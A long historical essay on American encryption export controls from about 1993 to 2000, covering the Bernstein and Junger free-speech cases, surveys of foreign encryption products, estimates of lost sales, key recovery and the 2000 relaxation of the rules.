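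He also described the method in an academic paper and in a set of English instructions. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, it told him the paper, the code and the instructions all needed a licence. The department released the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel repeatedly ruled for Bernstein. In April 1996, less than a month after Richey avoided the question, she held that source code was speech. In December she found ITAR's licensing of it unconstitutional, and in August 1997 she ruled the same way on the Commerce rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She ordered the government not to enforce those rules against Bernstein or others who used his program, but suspended the order while the government appealed.

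On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two to one. Fletcher (1999), writing for the majority in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

Fletcher first had to decide whether the rules affected speech closely enough for that presumption to apply. Bernstein had submitted statements from cryptographers who used source code to explain their methods to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The government did not seriously dispute this, but argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying any information to the user.

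Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program, a compiler, has translated it into object code, and that programmers write source code partly for people to read. More importantly, she did not accept that speech loses its protection because it has some practical function. She reasoned that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that the government's argument would then allow officials to require a licence for talking.

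She then examined the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard she thought hardly limited them. They could also avoid the 90-day limit on decisions by referring an application to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the department, which had to answer only "within a reasonable time", but could not go to court. The procedure therefore lacked the short, fixed deadline and prompt review by a judge that a licensing system for speech needs.

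The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. Fletcher did not hold that all software is speech, and she expressed no view on object code. Her reasoning relied heavily on the officials' discretion and the lack of safeguards, so a licensing system with clear criteria, deadlines and access to the courts might have survived. Direct and immediate harm to national security is one of the few grounds on which courts allow a prior restraint, but the government had not argued that publication would cause such harm, so she did not have to weigh it.

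Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to express ideas, but said that most people want it to encrypt things and very few can read it. He therefore regarded exporting it as conduct rather than expression. Nelson thought Bernstein might be entitled to protection for his own academic work but could not have the rules struck down for everybody. He also argued that the print exemption supported the government's case, because officials who wanted to suppress ideas about cryptography would hardly have let people export books full of code.

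Nelson and Fletcher disagreed largely about whose use of source code should count. Nelson considered the typical recipient, while Fletcher considered the scientists who had to ask permission to publish. Fletcher had the better evidence, since the government had submitted nothing to contradict the cryptographers' statements. The third judge, Myron Bright, joined her opinion but saw merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

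The government asked for a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, and on 30 September 1999 the chief judge announced that the court would grant the request (Hug, 1999). The same order withdrew Fletcher's opinion, so it no longer bound other courts. The government changed the rules again before the larger panel could hear the case.

### Junger v. Daley

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, and wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted were controlled items. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, including its encryption code, but would need a licence to export an electronic version with the same code.

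Junger sued without applying for a licence. District Judge James Gwin ruled against him in 1998. Gwin reasoned that encryption source code carries out encryption as well as describing it, and that in this respect it is no different from hardware built to encrypt. Nelson relied on this decision in his dissent the following year.

The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, reversed Gwin's decision on 4 April 2000. Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code even though it also has a function, and that courts should consider that function when deciding whether the government has justified a particular restriction.

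At that later stage, Martin wrote, the government would have to show that the harm it feared was real and that its rule would reduce that harm "in a direct and material way". He said national security could outweigh free speech, but the evidence in the case did not establish whether it did. He sent the case back so that the district court could consider the January 2000 rules and decide whether Junger could still challenge them as a whole.

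Of the three cases, only *Junger* left a standing appeals court ruling on free speech. That ruling settled for four states that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. Karn wrote in June 2000 that two appeals courts had reached this conclusion, but the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion almost nine months earlier.

Neither appeals court left a binding answer on whether the licence requirement was constitutional. Martin had reserved the question, and Fletcher's answer lost its force when the court withdrew her opinion. The courts also did not decide whether the government may restrict the export of source code on a disk while allowing it in a printed book, or whether the First Amendment protects object code, which, like a file of open model weights, is not meant for people to read.

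### The exception for publicly available source code

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), the January rule that freed most commercial encryption, also added section 740.13(e) to the EAR, which let anyone export publicly available encryption source code without a licence or prior review. The exporter had to send the government a copy of the code, or its internet address, by the time of publication. Someone who posted code openly was not responsible if a person in an embargoed country downloaded it, but could not knowingly send it there. Code did not qualify if its owner demanded a fee or royalty from companies that built commercial products with it.

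Giving notice is a much lighter burden than getting a licence, because officials cannot refuse a notice or delay publication. But the new paragraph was a licence exception. The code remained subject to the EAR, unlike most published software, so the government could withdraw the permission by amending its own rule.

The January exception covered only source code, although most users want compiled programs that are ready to run. A developer who also offered the compiled version, or object code, had to qualify under the ordinary rules for encryption products. In October 2000 the bureau extended the exception to object code compiled from eligible source code, if the object code was also available free or for no more than the cost of distribution.

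Bernstein's lawyers objected that the new rules still required him to notify both the Commerce Department and NSA when he published code electronically, but not when he published it on paper. The Ninth Circuit had returned his case to Patel in April 2000, and Bernstein amended his complaint to attack the rules. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer said the government would not use them to prosecute cryptographers engaged in legitimate research. Patel ended the case in 2003. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she did so for lack of standing, meaning that Bernstein no longer faced an injury that a court could remedy. *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003) reports that she said he could return if a serious threat of enforcement arose.

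Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government had repeatedly changed the regulations to derail his case. The timing gives this some support, since officials rewrote the rules while Karn's appeal was pending in 1996 and again before the Ninth Circuit's rehearing in 2000. But no appeals court ordered the changes, and software companies were pressing for looser controls in the same years for commercial reasons, so the timing alone does not show that the lawsuits caused the changes.

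The notice requirement outlasted the lawsuits by almost two decades. In 2011 the bureau, by then renamed BIS, removed published object code from the EAR if the matching source code qualified for the exception. In 2016 it also removed the source code, provided the author had sent the notice. In March 2021 it dropped the notice requirement for published code except code that uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved. A researcher who posts code for a cipher she invented, as Bernstein wanted to do, may still have to email BIS and NSA.

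## Foreign encryption products and development moved abroad, 1993 to 1999

Phil Karn argued in court that controlling the export of his disk protected nothing, because foreigners could already get the code on it. Software companies made the same argument about finished products. American export law has a procedure for testing such claims for most civilian goods. The government excluded encryption from it in 1996, so the two sides cited competing surveys instead. Meanwhile, some American companies had their encryption written abroad.

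### The foreign availability test

An exporter who invokes part 768 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, has to show four things about the rival product:

- It is available in fact, meaning that the buyer's country makes it or can get it from a third country.
- It comes from a source outside US jurisdiction.
- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.
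- Its quality is comparable, including in whatever feature led the government to impose the control.

Within 90 days of being refused a licence, the exporter can use the test to obtain it. The exporter can also use the test at any time to have the control lifted. Catalogues, manuals and trade articles count as evidence. The Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide. If the claim succeeds, the Secretary must approve the licence or lift the control, unless there is a separate foreign policy reason to keep the control or the President overrides the decision on national security grounds. A President who does so must negotiate with the foreign governments concerned to end the supply.

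An encryption program would meet the quantity condition almost automatically, since one copy can supply a whole country. Quality and the effect of foreign licensing would have been harder to settle. A product does not ordinarily count as available to a friendly country if buyers there need a licence from a government that controls the product in cooperation with the United States. All the main producing countries controlled encryption exports to some extent.

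Moving encryption to the Commerce list would have let exporters use the foreign availability test for the first time, but Clinton blocked this in his order of November 1996. He said that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products "are or appear to be available", and that the government could not argue about foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. The Secretary could still consider foreign products in a particular case, but exporters could not require this. Part 768 still excluded these encryption items in May 2026.

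Nobody outside the government could check the second reason. The order does not explain the first, but a government market study of 1995 suggests how a control could have an effect even when buyers could get an equally good foreign product. About three-quarters of the general-purpose software on sale abroad, such as word processors and databases, was American, and so were all the general-purpose products with encryption that the study found. Foreign encryption mostly came in separate security products, which customers usually had to order from the manufacturer. If American companies had been free to build strong encryption into programs that people already used, it would have reached many who would never have looked for it. The control could therefore keep many foreign messages readable.

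In 1999 some U.S. senators tried to bring back a version of the test by statute. One of them told a Senate hearing that their bill, PROTECT, would allow immediate export of strong encryption whenever foreign products offered the same strength. Congress did not pass the bill.

### The surveys

By October 1993, a survey that the Software Publishers Association had commissioned in May had found 264 foreign encryption products from 21 countries, 123 of which used DES, and 288 American ones (Walker 1993). The researchers collected product literature, trade articles and tips from the internet, and telephoned vendors whose descriptions were unclear. They left out voice and fax products. Stephen Walker, who presented the updated results to a House subcommittee, had worked for the Defense Department, including NSA, for 22 years before he founded Trusted Information Systems, a security company in Maryland.

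They also ordered encryption programs made in Britain, Denmark, Germany, Israel and Russia, and all of them arrived within days. Walker concluded that other governments barely restricted such sales. But every order went to an American address, and most were for DES, the American national standard. Commerce and NSA later suggested that some countries might treat exports to the United States leniently for that reason. The purchases showed that Americans could buy foreign encryption, but buyers in other countries, such as Syria, might have faced tighter restrictions.

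In July 1993 an administration representative also objected that the existence of foreign products was not enough, and that the industry had to show their effect on the market. Walker answered that Commerce required no such proof in similar cases. He was right that market share is not a condition of the Commerce test, but encryption was then under the State Department, which did not have to apply that test.

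The government next did its own study. According to *PRD/NSC 48*, a page in the Federation of American Scientists' archive, the National Security Advisor ordered the study in late 1994, Commerce and NSA finished it in July 1995, and the public got a censored version in January 1996. The privacy group EPIC, which was suing for the full text, circulated the summary in *Commerce Report on Crypto Availability* (1996).

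The Commerce Department asked its staff at 31 embassies about local demand and the American share of it. Sources in 14 countries said that the controls limited American sales, while sources in seven reported little or no effect. The department also sent a questionnaire to 206 software vendors and other interested parties, but only 36 encryption software producers completed it. In Senate testimony, Commerce's under secretary called the response disappointing (Reinsch (1996), in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*).

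For its part, NSA bought and examined 28 foreign encryption programs from 22 producers in ten countries. Twenty-one of the programs claimed to use DES. The agency found that some were less secure than advertised, but censors removed the details, so readers could not tell how many.

Commerce later made the study sound more conclusive than its published part was. In its annual chapter *Encryption* covering 1997, the department wrote that the study had found claims of widespread foreign availability to be inaccurate. But according to the published summary, NSA had confirmed that a significant number of foreign security products with encryption existed, mostly from western Europe. The next edition of *Encryption* repeated the claim and, in the same paragraph, cited a TIS count of 656 foreign products from 29 countries. The study's censored pages may have contained better support for the department's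 claim.

The best-known count came out in June 1999. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, started from the TIS database, posted requests for information on internet mailing lists, and searched buyers' guides and the web. In three weeks they found another 149 foreign products, which brought the total to 805 from 35 countries. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption.

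The total of 805 could be too low or too high. A three-week search must have missed many products. But the 656 products listed by December 1997 and the 149 added later sum to exactly 805, so Hoffman and colleagues apparently removed none from the earlier list, although software companies often discontinue products within a year or two. At least 167 of the products used ciphers with longer keys than DES, and this figure matters more than the total. American companies had generally been free to export 56-bit DES since the end of 1998, but they still could not match these stronger products in many foreign markets.

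Bruce Schneier, whose textbook Karn had tried to export on disk, repeated the exercise with two colleagues in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). They wanted to show that criminals could easily avoid any back door that Congress might require in American products. They asked readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter for examples and searched app stores and online lists. They found 865 products, a total they regarded as a lower bound, and could not assign 15 of them to a country. Very few products from the 1999 list were still there.

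| Survey | Foreign products | Countries | American products | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, October 1993 | 264 | 21 | 288 | 48% |
| TIS, December 1997 | 656 | 29 | 963 | 41% |
| Hoffman and colleagues, May 1999 | 805 | 35 | Not recounted | Unknown |
| Schneier and colleagues, February 2016 | 546 | 55, with the US | 304 | 63% |

The foreign share fell between 1993 and 1997, when the controls were strict, and was much higher in 2016, long after the United States had stopped restricting most exports. These percentages are rough because the surveys used different methods and may have covered some places more thoroughly than others. Still, if the controls had been the main reason foreign companies entered the market, one would expect the opposite pattern.

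### Quality, use and the case of Brokat

A count of foreign products shows that people abroad offer encryption for sale or download, but not whether it works well or whether anybody uses it. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American encryption to be about equal in quality, based on products that Network Associates had obtained over the years. Commerce said that American encryption was better on the whole. Wolfe, in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that foreign products were as good or better. Neither Commerce nor Hoffman and colleagues published test results.

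The competition to replace DES is better evidence of foreign skill. In 1997 the American government invited designs for a new standard cipher, and 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad. The winner, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard, was also foreign. Foreign cryptographers could therefore design first-rate ciphers, although programmers can still make mistakes when using a good cipher.

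Few customers could judge how well an encryption program was written. The Commerce Department acknowledged that they chose by price, features and advertised strength, so a badly written foreign program labeled as using DES could take a sale from a sound American one with a 40-bit key. This hurt American vendors but may have helped NSA, which could hope to read messages that the foreign program protected poorly.

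The surveys also gave every product the same weight. Netscape's browser, which had millions of users, would count the same as a file-scrambling utility that a student gave away. American products were the most widely used in both the 1995 market study and Schneier and colleagues' survey two decades later.

In September 1998, a committee that advised the President on encryption exports warned that counting foreign products did not accurately measure the effect of the controls. Its members came from industry, universities and law enforcement, and Hoffman and colleagues reprint its report. The committee was more worried about companies that used encryption to win other business, such as Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994. German banks wanted to offer services over the internet, but their customers' American browsers had only 40-bit encryption. Brokat sold the banks software that added 128-bit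 encryption to the connection. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market, and encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue.

Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a similar product called WebSecure, which sent a browser's traffic through a program that encrypted it with a 128-bit key. The 40-bit limit had created the demand for both companies' products. Other foreign sellers used the limit in their advertising. Cybernetica in Estonia, for example, told customers that its software had no "political" restrictions on key length.

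These companies also faced export rules. According to the committee, the German government often took two to three months to license a new product and six weeks to approve a routine shipment, which was hardly faster than the American government. But German exporters knew they would get the licence and could promise delivery in advance. A foreign customer might allow 30 days for bids and ask each bidder to guarantee an export licence. American companies often could not give that guarantee in time, and some lost the chance to bid.

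### Writing the code abroad

An American company could not freely send its engineers abroad to write encryption software. Clinton's order also covered help to foreigners, and from the end of 1996 Americans needed a licence to knowingly assist them, including by training them, in developing or manufacturing controlled encryption abroad. The Bureau of Export Administration said that teaching or discussing cryptography, for example at a university, did not by itself break the rule. Programs written by foreigners also came under the EAR once they were in the United States, so a company that imported one could not freely export it again.

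American companies could legally work with foreign programmers, but could provide only money, a brand name and specifications that were already public. The foreign programmers had to write the encryption without American help, and foreign customers had to receive it from outside the United States. A company might have broken the law if an American engineer answered one technical question from the foreign team. The President's advisers called such partnerships highly risky, though not unlawful in themselves.

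TIS had taken this route by 1993, under the State Department's rules. The British Ministry of Defence was interested in its email encryption program, but the program used DES, so TIS could not export it even to an ally's military. TIS made a 40-bit version and got permission to export it, but found no customers. Its London office then hired British scientists to write a new version from the same international specifications. Walker told Congress that TIS could apparently import the British version for sale in the United States, although it could not send the American one to Britain.

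Other American companies found different ways to keep the encryption code foreign:

- **C2Net**, in Oakland, California, had the encryption for its Stronghold web server written outside the United States. It could therefore sell strong encryption to foreign customers as well as Americans.
- **Sun Microsystems** announced in 1997 that it would sell a program by Elvis+, a Russian company in which it held a small stake. Sun had published the specification for the underlying protocol and maintained that the Russians had worked from that alone. The Commerce Department investigated whether Sun had given them any help.
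- **Network Associates**, which had bought PGP Inc., arranged in 1998 for the Swiss company cnlab to produce an international edition of PGP. The Swiss worked from the printed source code, as the volunteers who scanned PGP 5.0 had done, and the American company's Dutch subsidiary sold the result.
- **RSA Data Security** opened an Australian unit in January 1999 and hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson. They had written SSLeay, a free version of the protocol that protected web traffic, in Australia, so RSA could build on code that was already outside American control.

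OpenBSD, a free operating system that Theo de Raadt ran from Calgary, had many American contributors but no American parent company. Canada did not restrict the export of freely available software unless it came from the United States. The project therefore took its cryptographic code only from people working outside the United States, while Americans contributed to the rest of the system. Days before the rules changed in January 2000, Hecker (2000) was still explaining in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* how the controls affected American developers and companies involved in open-source encryption projects.

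### How much development moved

Hoffman and colleagues did not record how many of the 805 products had American owners or backers, so nobody can calculate the share of development that moved abroad. The share was probably small. Few American arrangements are known, and most date from after 1993, when Walker's survey had already found 264 foreign products. Hoffman and colleagues describe nine foreign competitors in detail, none of which began as an offshoot of an American company. Sophos, in Britain, had been in data security since 1985, and Entrust had grown out of the Canadian telephone-equipment maker Nortel.

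Few American programmers seem to have lost their jobs to these arrangements, because the companies mostly hired foreigners who already had the skills and employed them where they already lived. The United States lost new work that companies would otherwise have done at home, which Walker called the export of American jobs. Hoffman and colleagues thought the technology was not leaving the United States, since many other countries already had the expertise.

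The controls helped some foreign companies grow. Brokat is the clearest case, and the President's advisers believed that partnerships with American firms had also strengthened encryption companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel. But the large majority of foreign products probably came from companies that would have entered the market anyway, as more people used the internet and wanted to protect what they sent. The ban on assistance probably also limited how much work moved abroad, because American firms could not train a foreign team and had to find one that could already do the job.

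## Cost estimates and the relaxation of encryption controls, 1995 to 2000

Few American companies had their encryption written abroad. Most followed the rules and complained about the foreign sales they lost as a result. Trade groups estimated the losses at billions of dollars, but national security officials thought these estimates were considerably overstated. Even so, the government relaxed the controls in stages from the end of 1996, and by October 2000 it had freed most commercial exports from them.

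### Estimates of lost sales

The best-known figure came from the Computer Systems Policy Project (CSPP), a group of 13 large American technology companies, including IBM and AT&T, that paid for its own study. According to a newspaper summary relayed to an internet mailing list in *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996), American companies would lose up to 30 percent of the $200 billion in computer-system sales expected in 2000.

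The National Research Council gives a fuller breakdown of the December 1995 study. CSPP estimated the "potential" exposure at $3 billion to $6 billion of annual revenue from cryptographic products, and another $30 billion to $60 billion from the computer systems sold with them. About nine-tenths of the total therefore depends on customers rejecting whole American computer systems because of their encryption. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* soon dropped these qualifications. It said the controls could cost "domestic encryption manufacturers" as much as $60 billion, ten times CSPP's highest estimate for cryptographic products.

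In April 1998 Erik Olbeter and Christopher Hamilton of the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, published a second large estimate. They estimated that the government's policy would cost at least $35 billion over five years (Gillogly, 1998, *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*). Their upper estimate was $96 billion, or $140 billion if the government also required key escrow, in which a third party keeps a spare key (McCullagh, 1998, *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*). Olbeter described the study as the first systematic calculation from outside the high-tech industry. Neither Gillogly nor McCullagh names a funder.

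The institute counted indirect losses as well as lost sales. If a company kept using an expensive private network because it did not trust the security of a cheaper one, the institute included the extra expense in the total. Spread evenly, the estimate comes to between $7 billion and $19 billion a year, and even the higher figure is less than a third of CSPP's upper estimate for 2000. The key escrow part looks high. It adds almost $9 billion a year, whereas the Congressional Budget Office had estimated in September 1997 that escrow would cost consumers between $200 million and $2 billion a year.

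Two earlier figures that the council collected were much lower. The Business Software Alliance estimated the revenue at risk in 1993, and a National Computer Security Association survey added up the losses that companies knew about.

| Estimate | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Revenue then at risk | $6–9 billion |
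| CSPP, 1995 | Potential revenue exposed in 2000 | $33–66 billion |
| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | Direct and indirect losses over five years | $35–96 billion |

All the larger estimates depend on what foreign customers would have bought without the controls, which nobody could observe. The council gave the example of a foreign project that needs encryption. An American firm may not bid because it does not expect a licence in time, or it may offer 40-bit encryption and lose. It may lose to a foreign rival without learning whether encryption was the reason. The customer may also never invite an American bid, perhaps because of the controls or because American products cost too much.

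Even a sale that a firm clearly lost because of encryption is hard to value. The loss on a cipher program is simply its price, but when a customer rejects office software because its encryption is weak, the firm loses the whole price of a product the customer mainly wanted for writing documents. Some losses might also have lasted for years. Lotus found that once about 200 people in a company used Notes, its program for group work, demand grew until the whole company had it. A foreign rival that reached that many users first could be very hard to displace.

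The council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It was fairly confident only that the market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year, and it expected that figure to grow.

Lost sales also overstate the loss to the economy, because the people and money that would have gone into the lost product can usually make something else. A Congressional Research Service analysis of export controls in general put the true cost at a fraction of the lost sales. It cited estimates of $500 million to $14 billion for the cost of the controls in recent years. CSPP's forecast for encryption alone was several times the higher figure, but it measured lost revenue rather than the cost to the economy. Nobody could check the forecast against events, because the government lifted most of the controls in the second week of January 2000.

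### The National Research Council's advice

The Departments of Defense and Commerce paid for the council's study. Thirteen of the 16 committee members had security clearances, and those 13 concluded that the public could debate encryption policy sensibly without the classified details.

The council accepted that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption abroad because so much of the world's software was American. But the major powers used their own ciphers, which American export rules could not affect. The council also noted that few Americans used encryption, even though they could legally buy it at any strength, so the controls were probably only part of the reason foreigners did not use it.

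Slow adoption of encryption helped the intelligence agencies, because even 40-bit encryption made it much harder to pick out interesting messages in bulk. According to the National Research Council, raising the export limit from 40 bits to 56 would not make this much harder, but the agencies would probably be able to read fewer of the messages they picked. The council thought the agencies' ability to listen in would decline in the long run under any export rules, but that keeping some of the controls would "buy time" for them to adjust.

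It therefore recommended that the government relax the controls progressively but not eliminate them:

- Products with 56-bit DES should be easy to export, and the government should raise the limit from time to time as technology improved.
- Approved companies should be able to get stronger products quickly if they agreed to hand over decrypted text in response to a lawful request.
- The State Department should presume that it would approve an application. One option was automatic approval if the department did not refuse within 14 days of NSA's consent.

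In return, vendors would have to give the government full technical specifications, including source code if necessary, under a promise of confidentiality.

The council also argued for relaxation on intelligence grounds. If foreign vendors took over the market, the government would know less about the encryption that foreigners used and have less influence over it, because foreign products did not go through American licensing.

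It also predicted that DES would be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only very well-funded organisations could search for a key. The EFF's $250,000 machine found one about two years later, which supported the advice to keep raising the limit but weakened the case for the limit itself.

### Key recovery, 1996 to 1998

The Clinton administration also moved to 56 bits, but it attached a condition that the council had not proposed. When control of commercial encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996, the State Department kept control only of cryptography designed or adapted for military use, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996). The Justice Department gained a vote on encryption exports.

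Under the new rules, a company could export 56-bit products without key recovery if it agreed to develop a key-recovery system within two years, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains. The company had to file a plan, and Commerce reviewed its progress every six months. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length, but the exporter had to tell the government in advance who would hold the spare key.

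The policy was also aimed at the domestic market. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* points out that most companies did not want to make two versions of a product, so easing exports of products with key recovery would influence what Americans could buy.

The council had already explained why customers were unlikely to want key recovery for their messages. A business may need a spare key for stored files in case an employee loses the original, but it has little use for a spare key to messages in transit, because the sender normally still has the text. The police and the intelligence agencies were mainly interested in messages in transit, so the administration was asking companies to sell a feature that mostly served the government.

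The government soon made more exceptions. In May 1997 Commerce said it would approve exports of any key length for products designed specifically for financial transactions. On 16 September 1998 Vice President Al Gore announced a much broader relaxation. In *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998), the White House ended the requirement for key-recovery plans and promised a licence exception for 56-bit products. Several kinds of customer could now have encryption of any strength, with or without key recovery. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President* (1998), products that let a network's operator recover messages could be exported under a standing arrangement with Commerce to companies in 42 countries, except munitions makers.

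The Bureau of Export Administration put most of this into effect on 31 December 1998. It created License Exception ENC, which companies could use after a technical review to export 56-bit products everywhere except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Outside those countries, foreign subsidiaries of American companies could receive products of any key length for their own use. Insurers, medical organisations and online merchants could also receive them, but only in listed countries.

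Some of these categories had awkward definitions. An online merchant could use strong encryption to take orders and payments but not to let customers write to each other. Hospitals qualified, but foreign drug manufacturers did not. Chips and toolkits that could add encryption to other products still needed a licence unless they went to a subsidiary of an American company.

### The Wassenaar limits of December 1998

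The United States also wanted other countries to control encryption, since their companies could otherwise sell products that American companies could not export. It worked through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 states that agreed on common lists of arms and dual-use goods and applied them through their own laws. Until 1998, a general note to the lists exempted mass-market software, including encryption software of any strength.

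For encryption, the members replaced that exemption in December 1998 with a Cryptography Note, which freed mass-market hardware and software with keys of up to 64 bits from control. Stronger mass-market products went on the common list, so members were supposed to review their export. The members also freed other encryption products of up to 56 bits and some key-exchange products of up to 512 bits.

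The agreement therefore loosened the controls on weak products and tightened them on strong mass-market software. The United States had formally won a common limit, but each member decided for itself how to license products above 64 bits, so a government that wanted to help its exporters could readily approve them. Nine months later, the United States abandoned key length as the main test for commercial exports.

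### The rule of 14 January 2000

On 16 September 1999, a year after Gore's announcement, the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) presented a new policy as a continuation of the old one. Commerce would review products before sale, collect simpler reports afterwards and keep a separate process for strong encryption sold to foreign governments. Companies and privacy groups criticised the draft regulations, and Commerce broadened several provisions before it issued the final text in January.

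The Bureau of Export Administration rewrote License Exception ENC so that it depended more on the customer than on the strength of the cipher. A company could now sell products of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers in every country except the same seven. This general permission replaced the special categories for banks, hospitals and online merchants. It also removed a restriction that had limited some foreign companies to using a product internally.

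"Retail" products received the widest permission, since exporters could sell them to government customers too. The bureau decided what counted as retail from a product's functions, sales volume and distribution method. It also considered whether customers could modify the product and whether they needed substantial help from the supplier, not counting calls to a help desk. A web browser would normally qualify, but a network system that the supplier's engineers had to install and maintain might not.

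Most products still needed a technical review before their first export. The company submitted a description and, unless the bureau told it otherwise, could sell to non-government customers 30 days after the bureau received a complete request. The bureau said it would use the review to classify the product, not to delay or deny a sale. To lengthen the key in a product that had already passed review, a company needed only a letter from a corporate official certifying that the encryption was otherwise unchanged.

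Exporters also had to report some sales afterwards, but the bureau dropped this requirement for many products and adapted the remaining reports to the records businesses already kept. The bureau estimated that the whole rule would save exporters about 211 hours of paperwork a year, a much smaller benefit to companies than knowing in advance that they could sell.

The rule also helped with hiring. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2000) announced that foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed an export licence to work on encryption in the United States.

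### What stayed controlled

A company still needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments, although the bureau said it might look favourably on civil uses. An internet provider abroad could buy any encryption product to serve the general public, but needed a licence to run a private network for a government agency. Source code that its owner kept confidential could go only to non-government customers, and only after a review. Military cryptography remained on the Munitions List, and the embargoes also covered Serbia and the parts of Afghanistan under Taliban control.

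In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration removed the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private customers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan, Australia and Poland, but kept both for exports to all other countries.

Mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits remained under License Exception ENC until June 2002. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then allowed companies to export them to most destinations without a licence or an exception, once the products had passed a 30-day review. BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) ended the 30-day wait for most of these products. A company could register online, classify the product itself, start exporting at once and send in a yearly report. The 2010 rule also removed encryption controls from many products in which encryption only supports another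 main purpose, such as household appliances. Encryption products that stayed on the controlled list still needed a licence or an exception for every country except Canada.

### Why the government relaxed the controls

McCullagh (1999) noted in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* that Attorney General Janet Reno was still warning Congress about the dangers of encryption in July 1999. Two months later, she appeared with Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre at a White House briefing to present the new policy (*Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg*, 1999). Any explanation of the reversal has to account for its timing as well as its direction.

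Congress had been pressing for looser rules for several years. Members of the 105th Congress, which sat in 1997 and 1998, introduced seven bills on encryption or computer security. All five House committees that received the main one, H.R. 695, reported it to the full House. In 1999 its successor, the SAFE bill, again went through five committees. Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations supported freer exports, while Armed Services and Intelligence produced much more restrictive versions.

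In the Senate, the Commerce Committee approved the PROTECT bill, which would have freed products of up to 64 bits for export immediately and, according to the U.S. Senate hearing, 128-bit products for a broad group of users. Congress passed neither bill, so it did not force the change. But the administration's announcement was at least as permissive on key length as PROTECT, which removed much of the reason to legislate.

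The coming election may explain why the administration acted when it did. The technology news site CIOL reported that pressure from industry lobbyists was starting to hurt the Democrats' chances of keeping the White House and winning back Congress in 2000. Gore, who had announced the 1998 easing, was running for president. The dates fit this explanation well, but the motive is a reporter's inference.

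The Ninth Circuit had ruled for Daniel Bernstein in May 1999, four months before the announcement. The ruling probably helps explain why the government freed published source code, a provision that Commerce widened after criticism of its draft. It explains little about the rest of the rule, because companies sold browsers and office programs as object code, and no court had said that companies could export object code without a licence.

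The existence of foreign encryption products cannot alone explain why the government relaxed the controls in 1999. Walker had found hundreds of them in 1993, and the government knew of them but kept the controls for another six years. Foreign supply, which industry groups such as CCIA pointed to, did make the controls harder to defend each year.

European policy had a clearer effect, at least on the last step. In the January 2000 rule, the bureau noted companies' concern that the European Union might let encryption move freely among its members and certain other countries, and promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage. The administration announced the matching American concession in July, and the October rule applied it to the whole European Union. The text of the rules contains no comparable evidence for the larger decision of September 1999.

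The growth of electronic commerce best explains the general direction of the relaxation. The government relaxed controls on strong encryption first for banks, then for insurers, medical organisations and online shops, and finally for nearly everyone. Each group needed to exchange confidential information with outsiders over the internet. Limiting the relaxation to particular industries was difficult because an online shop's customers are members of the public who use ordinary browsers. The collapse of key recovery also mattered, because once the administration had dropped that condition in 1998, it could no longer allow strong encryption generally and still be sure of reading it.

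The agencies' own needs had changed too. Hamre said that the Defense Department and the intelligence community strongly supported the new policy, because the military depended on computer networks and was "just as vulnerable in Cyberspace as anyone". The administration also planned a technical centre, run by the FBI, to help the police deal with encrypted evidence. In September 1999 it asked Congress to fund the centre. These plans suggest that officials were preparing to cope with strong encryption. But Hamre was speaking for an administration that had already made its decision, so his statement is weak evidence that the agencies had wanted the policy.

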